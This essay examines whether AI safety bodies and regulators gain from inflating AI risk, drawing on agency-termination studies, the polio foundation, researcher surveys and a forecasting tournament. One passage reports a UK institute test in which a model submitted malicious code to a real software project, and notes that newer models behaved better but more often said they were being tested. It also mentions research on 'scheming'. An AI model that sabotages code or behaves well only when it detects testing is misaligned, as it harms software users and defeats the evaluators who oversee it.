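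Weiss-Blatt and colleagues expected the doomsaying to lose its dominance, because panics run in cycles and people calm down as they get used to a technology. More than two years later, Thierer described an intense panic among the press, policymakers and the public. That also counts somewhat against the theory, though the cycle may be long, or people may have had new reasons to worry. The 2024 paper set no date by which the fear should have faded, so we can't use it to decide between these explanations.

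### Problems that come back

Some problems recur, so working on them continually isn't a sign of failure. A food inspector who passes today's meat still has to inspect tomorrow's. AI developers likewise keep releasing new systems, and we may learn little about the next model from testing the last one. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post that gives its author's personal views, supports a federal testing programme partly because it would provide an institutional foundation for keeping up with a quickly changing technology. An agency's age is therefore not evidence against it. The agency should be judged by whether new products do less harm than they would have done without inspection, and someone else should measure this.

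Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, go further and blame some of today's problems on the lack of a specialist regulator. In programming, "technical debt" refers to early shortcuts that make all later work on the software harder. Ramzanali and Lenhart think the United States has built up a similar debt by stretching laws written for other industries to cover search engines, app stores, data brokers and now AI. They want Congress to rebuild the system around a new expert agency. Their argument is nearly the reverse of the Shirky principle, because on their account the problem persists because an institution is missing. The argument needs the same kind of evidence as the Shirky principle, a comparison between markets that had a specialist regulator and similar ones that did not.

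Legislators can also plan for an agency outliving its usefulness. A sunset clause ends a law or agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause is weaker because it only requires someone to reassess the law, which stays in force if nobody acts.

Utah put a sunset clause in its AI law. Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024) created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a programme that lets companies test AI under temporarily relaxed rules. A year later, Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) postponed the repeal of the whole act to 1 July 2027. A critic could say that a temporary office had already secured an extension. But according to a later update to Werner's *Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), the legislature also narrowed the law's disclosure requirements in 2025. If growing fear had driven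 the extension, one would expect legislators to have widened those requirements.

The Utah case also shows how easy renewal can be, since a sunset clause forces a vote but doesn't require anyone to look at evidence first. The summary of the 2025 bill lists the new date as its only change and includes no finding about whether the office had done any good.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems. According to a summary by LegisTrack, a website that tracks bills, the programme would end after seven years unless renewed, but the bill also requires a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight. If the programme's own staff write that plan, they will be advising Congress on whether their work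 should continue. Congress could avoid this by having an outside auditor write it.

### Capture and compliance

People often confuse self-perpetuation with regulatory capture. In the usual story of capture, large AI companies stress the danger so that governments will write rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Those companies don't exist to solve the danger, so they aren't preserving a problem they were set up to solve. The regulator would also behave differently in each case. A self-perpetuating regulator would exaggerate the dangers of every company's products, while a captured one would go easy on the largest firms. Supporters of regulation worry about capture too. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026), an article in the left-leaning *New Republic*, argues for regulating AI but against leaving the design of the rules to Anthropic and OpenAI.

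In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches and invests in AI, complains about regulatory capture and personal profit. He writes that someone who persuades lawmakers to burden AI developers could then build a business helping those developers comply. As an example, he mentions a "concerning conflict of interest" involving a prominent backer of SB 1047, a proposed AI safety law in California. He does not name the backer or describe the business in the letter.

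This is closer to bootlegging than anything Andreessen found among safety researchers, because a compliance business earns its money from the law itself. It would earn just as much if the danger were imaginary or the law worked perfectly, so its owner doesn't need the danger to last. A backer with a stake in such a business should disclose it and could also sell it, but neither step would change the merits of SB 1047. Ng largely accepts this, writing that a person's motives are hard to guess and that arguments about substance matter most.

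He also describes how people can become alarmist without planning to profit. They make a mild warning, get attention and praise for it, make a stronger one, and then feel bound to stay consistent. This is plausible but very hard to test on any particular person, as is Barnett's view that friends shape opinions more than money does.

### Alexander and Petti on the companies' motives

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), is the fullest recent reply to the charges about company motives. Alexander considers the charges that AI companies warn of extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract from present harms, or to capture regulation, and he calls all three clearly false. He cites a survey of AI researchers to argue that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He also argues that company leaders were worried before they had companies,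 and that such plots would be incredibly stupid.

Alexander's best evidence concerns Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the technology industry, Amodei debated the risks of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he was already talking about an arms race in which companies neglected safety. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies to prevent one. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

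This makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented the worry to sell a product. It doesn't rule out capture, because a sincere person can still support rules that suit their company, and may find those rules easier to believe in. In Yandle's terms, the same executive can be both Baptist and bootlegger. The story about Brockman also suggests that AI company leaders did not all have the same motives.

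Alexander's list of worried outsiders is a little less independent than he suggests. He writes that Geoffrey Hinton was not affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he left in 2023 to warn people. Alexander also cites researchers who resigned, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Such sacrifices are good evidence of sincerity, but they don't show how common the worry is, since people who resign to warn others are bound to be worried.

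Three weeks earlier, Matthew Petti had attacked the same warnings in the libertarian magazine Reason without accusing anyone of greed. He found it odd that the most dramatic warnings came from inside the companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, for example, estimated a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade. Petti attributes such warnings to an "almost religious belief" in the coming of superintelligence, which he says many AI researchers share with their fiercest critics. Citing Torres, he argues that the two camps hold the same philosophical assumptions, including those of effective altruism.

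Alexander's evidence of sincerity doesn't count against Petti, who already assumes it. Petti argues that the safety movement would keep AI in the hands of an "unaccountable monopoly", and that a ban on uncontrolled research would leave the public ignorant of the technology and unable to defend itself against harmful uses. This charge of unintended entrenchment is more serious than a charge of greed, because it could be true even if everyone involved were honest.

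Petti supports this partly with *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by AI safety writers. In the happier one, the American government puts all the AI companies under presidential control. But this scenario is not a policy, and proposals from people who fear superintelligence would affect competition in different ways. Licences that only two or three companies could obtain would concentrate AI much as Petti fears, whereas a pause that applied to every developer would probably hurt the leading companies most.

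## What the evidence shows about the points in dispute

### How long agencies last

Part of the evidence on whether institutions outlive their problems comes from political scientists' counts of American government agencies. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman compared the federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973 and found that 27 of the 175 in the earlier group, about 15%, had disappeared. This seemed to confirm an old belief that agencies, once created, last forever.

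Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, showed that Kaufman's method favoured survivors because it missed every agency created after 1923 and abolished before 1973. It also covered only agencies inside executive departments, which may last longer than others. Lewis followed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by the end of 1997. He gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Lewis's agencies ended at a rate of nearly 4% a year, compared with about 0.3% for Kaufman's.

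Some of these endings were partial. Lewis counted an agency as ended if it disappeared along with its functions or if its name, location and function all changed. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 and gave its remaining work to a new Surface Transportation Board. Some of the other agencies were designed to be temporary.

Lewis found that agencies were most at risk of being abolished when their political opponents came to power. Under President Eisenhower, for example, the agriculture secretary abolished the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, which had annoyed members of Congress with unwelcome forecasts of cotton prices. The bureau had not solved the problems of farming. Lewis's count refutes the claim that agencies never die, but it leaves open whether they try to preserve their problems, since opponents can abolish an agency that does. Neither Lewis nor Kaufman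 measured whether the agencies made the problems last longer.

### The polio foundation

The American polio foundation is a better test because its problem had a clear solution. President Franklin Roosevelt created the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 "to lead, direct, and unify the fight" against polio, according to *Marching to a Different Mission* in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. By 1954, PBS reports, it was collecting nearly half of all donations to American health charities, although tuberculosis, heart disease and cancer were all greater threats to public health. The foundation therefore had a great deal to lose from a cure.

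The foundation paid for a polio vaccine anyway. University of Cincinnati Libraries' *The Albert B. Sabin Digitization Project* (2011) records that the foundation's grants supported both Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who developed the two main polio vaccines. After the success of Salk's vaccine became public on 12 April 1955, reporters asked the foundation's head, Basil O'Connor, what it would do next. According to an oral history at Columbia University, he said it was considering mental health, which he called the greatest single problem facing Americans, but it chose arthritis and birth defects instead. The person interviewed thought this a great shame and did not know the reason for it. The foundation, now called the March of Dimes, dates its work on birth defects from 1958.

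The sociologist David Sills studied the foundation's volunteers while its future was still unsettled. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* presents his 1957 book, *The Volunteers*, as still relevant to what happens to volunteers' energy once their job is done. O'Connor's answer in 1955 suggests that the foundation had decided to continue before it had found a new purpose. A critic can fairly call that self-interested, but the foundation had already helped to end the problem that justified its existence.

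The case also shows that an organization can attract funding far out of proportion to the harm its problem causes and still solve the problem. But one famous success can't show how often this happens. AI safety organizations may also never face a test as clear as a vaccine trial, whose result nearly everyone accepts, because there is no agreed test for showing that advanced AI is safe.

### What AI researchers think

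If pay explains the alarm about AI, people whose pay doesn't depend on that alarm should be much calmer. The largest relevant survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, took part.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered a survey question on the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very large numbers. Other respondents saw a version about losing control of AI or one with a time limit, and the medians for all three versions were 5% or 10%. Depending on the version, between 41% and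 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. Alexander cites a newer round of the survey, from 2024, in which more than half of 1,580 researchers gave at least 10%.

Most of these people make their living by advancing AI, so alarm about it goes against their financial interest. In 2023, 68% also thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Of those asked about people's worries over future AI, 55% thought the worries came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

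A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that unconcerned researchers may have ignored the invitation. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to this kind of criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, noting that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that 95% of people who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

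That last result is good evidence that enthusiasts did not produce the median. But people who have barely considered a question may pick a small round number, such as 5%. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which members of the public estimated the risk of extinction from AI. When the experimenters asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the typical answer fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million. AI researchers' estimates probably depend less on how the question is asked, but the survey can't show how much less. It does show that many of them don't rule out the danger.

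Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the framing of the questions and the survey's connection to effective altruism. That connection is through Open Philanthropy, the biggest funder in Weiss-Blatt's account, which helped pay for the survey, including about $50 to each respondent. But respondents received the same amount whatever they answered, and only 10.3% said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

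People who choose to work on the danger give higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Pay might explain some of the difference, but so might selection, since people who think a danger is large are more likely to work on it. Selection can be strong even where nobody is paid. At a public event on the subject at Harvard University, the audience's average estimate before the talks was 50.5%, although the question differed slightly from Grace's and was asked more than two years later.

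### The forecasting tournament

Another comparison is less favourable to the people who are worried. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together experts on various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how participants exchanged arguments and could earn money by persuading one another. Grace and colleagues report that the two groups' median estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 were far apart.

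| Group | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% |
| AI experts | 3% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% |

The AI experts' risk estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. In an online discussion of the gap, one commenter blamed incentives, since the job security and status of AI safety workers depend on the risk being high. Another replied that AI developers gain just as clearly from playing the risk down, so incentives could also explain estimates that are too low. The same explanation could be applied to nuclear war or climate change. Because it fits any disagreement, it can't be used to determine which side is biased. The second commenter accepted that motivated reasoning might play some part but wanted separate evidence of it.

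The table contains a little such evidence. Experts on nuclear and biological risk have no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger from AI, yet their figure was five times the superforecasters'. But they were not fully independent of the AI safety movement. About 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in unlikely catastrophes.

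Selection can also affect the group of general forecasters, since one who came to believe that AI was very dangerous might have left to work on AI safety, leaving the less worried ones behind. The tournament was not designed to separate the effects of pay and selection. The best way to do that would be to record people's estimates before they take a job in AI safety and again several years later, and to compare any change with that of similar people who took other jobs.

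Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion in a forecasting tournament barely moved either side. They think this fits people who look for confirming evidence when nobody will soon be able to prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. They also made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years. This pattern is the tournament result that best supports a charge of threat inflation, but it isn't decisive, because it would also appear if the worried participants believed that the danger was some way off.

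Some of the short-term forecasts can now be checked. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Across four measures of AI ability, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025, and experts 8.6%.

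So the experts had not exaggerated how fast AI would improve. This is only limited evidence in their favour, because a machine can get much better at mathematics without becoming more likely to kill anyone. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology. The people with the best short-term records did not lean towards any particular view of the long-term risks. The checks therefore give no good reason to prefer either group's estimate of the risk of extinction.

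### Good news and closures

An organization that needs a problem to persist should be reluctant to publish signs that the problem is shrinking. AI Impacts, which runs Grace's survey and has ties to the AI safety community, published such signs. Between 2022 and 2023, the average probability that researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Grace and colleagues report these declines in the body of their paper but not in the abstract, which does include the finding that researchers expected powerful AI sooner than before. They also cite the superforecasters' low estimate and a 2019 survey in which the median for extremely bad outcomes was only 2%.

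State institutes have published mixed results as well. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, the model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. In its October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the institute disclosed that newer Claude models attacked less when it replayed the scenario. An institute that depended on fear would prefer to leave that result out. The newer models also said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real work. A suspicious reader might note that this caveat keeps the institute's work necessary, but an honest tester would also have to mention it.

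Examples like these show that safety bodies sometimes publish good news, but not how much of it they withhold. Outsiders could tell which results were missing only if the bodies registered their tests before running them. Inside AI companies, the pressure seems to favor good news. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a former OpenAI researcher said there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides.

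AI safety bodies have also closed or changed, mostly because someone else decided they should. In April 2024 the University of Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, which had studied extinction risks since 2005. A month later OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team, which it had announced less than a year earlier to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Like many of the agencies in Lewis's study, both lost the support of a more powerful body. Neither had finished its work, and we can't tell from the closures whether the staff would ever have chosen to stop.

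In 2025, the British government turned its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute, and the American government replaced its own with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One could call this goal succession, but the governments imposed it. MIRI came closer to a voluntary closure when it gave up most of its technical research, but it turned to a more alarming message. In none of these cases did an AI safety organization decide that the danger was small and shut down. That may mean very little because the field is young, or it could mean that the danger isn't small.

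### How much to discount a warning

If an organization stands to gain from alarm, its warnings should count for less, and a made-up example shows roughly how much less. In the example, 100 of 1,000 possible dangers are real, so any one of them has a 10% chance of being real before anyone warns about it.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 possible dangers are real. A body whose income depends on alarm warns about 95% of the real dangers and 80% of the false ones, which makes 95 correct warnings and 720 false ones. If we know only that this body has issued a warning, the chance that the danger is real is 95 out of 815, or about 11.7%. An independent body warns about 90% of the real dangers and 30% of the false ones, which makes 90 correct warnings and 270 false ones. Its warning raises the chance from 10% to 90 out of 360, or 25%.

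In this example, the interested body's warning is very weak evidence that a danger is real. It would be evidence against the danger only if the body were more likely to warn about a false danger than a real one, and a financial interest gives it no reason to do that. Its silence would also be informative. The body stays silent about only 5 real dangers and 180 false ones, so a danger it doesn't warn about has less than a 3% chance of being real. It therefore matters whether safety bodies publish good news.

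The calculation also shows that arguments over salaries are about the rate of false warnings. Andreessen in effect puts that rate close to 100%, and defenders of safety researchers put it much lower. Nobody has measured it. A second independent warning would raise the chance from 25% to 50%, but one from a group with the same donors and experts might barely raise it.

An organization's interest in a conclusion is a reason to doubt claims we have to take on its word, but not evidence we can check. If a safety organization publishes a test in which a model deceives its users, and a rival laboratory repeats the test with the same result, the salaries of the people who designed it no longer matter. Dismissing the result because of who found it would be the genetic fallacy. But if an organization with an interest in the result refuses to provide its data, that is a good reason to be more sceptical.

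Much of the argument about extinction falls between these two kinds of evidence. Anyone with access to a model can repeat an experiment on it, but using the result to forecast human extinction still requires judgement, and the discount applies to that judgement.

### Reducing the conflict of interest

The most useful safeguards reduce the need to trust anyone. Transformer reports that researchers, funders and company staff in the field often live and work in the same few places, and that much research appears on the community's own websites without formal review. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. Transformer also quotes critics of research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. They fear that researchers who expect such behaviour will see more of it than there is, as some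 ape-language researchers did fifty years ago. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so this is also a small example of donors paying for criticism of the work they support.

Reviewers from outside the community would help, especially if they had no stake in whether the danger turned out to be large. Outside review need not delay publication, which is the usual objection to it. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to review a paper, a long time in AI, but researchers can publish a result at once and pay outsiders to try to reproduce it afterwards. Grace and colleagues have already put their anonymized data online, so a critic who distrusts their funders can redo the analysis.

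A grant that depends on finding dangers would repeat the mistake of the Hanoi rat bounty. Funders can avoid this by paying a fixed amount for each completed test, whatever the result, particularly if the testing body knows it won't lose the next contract over an unexciting result.

Another proposal is for AI companies to pay cash instead of equity to the employees who judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. By Kwa's figures, a researcher on OpenAI's Preparedness team may receive more in shares than in salary, and those shares could lose value if the researcher's findings delay a product. Paying only cash would remove that reason to play down a risk, although the company would probably have to offer much more of it to compete for the same people. It would not stop a manager from ignoring or dismissing them. It also would not address the opposite bias that Andreessen alleges, since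 the charities he has in mind have no shares to give.
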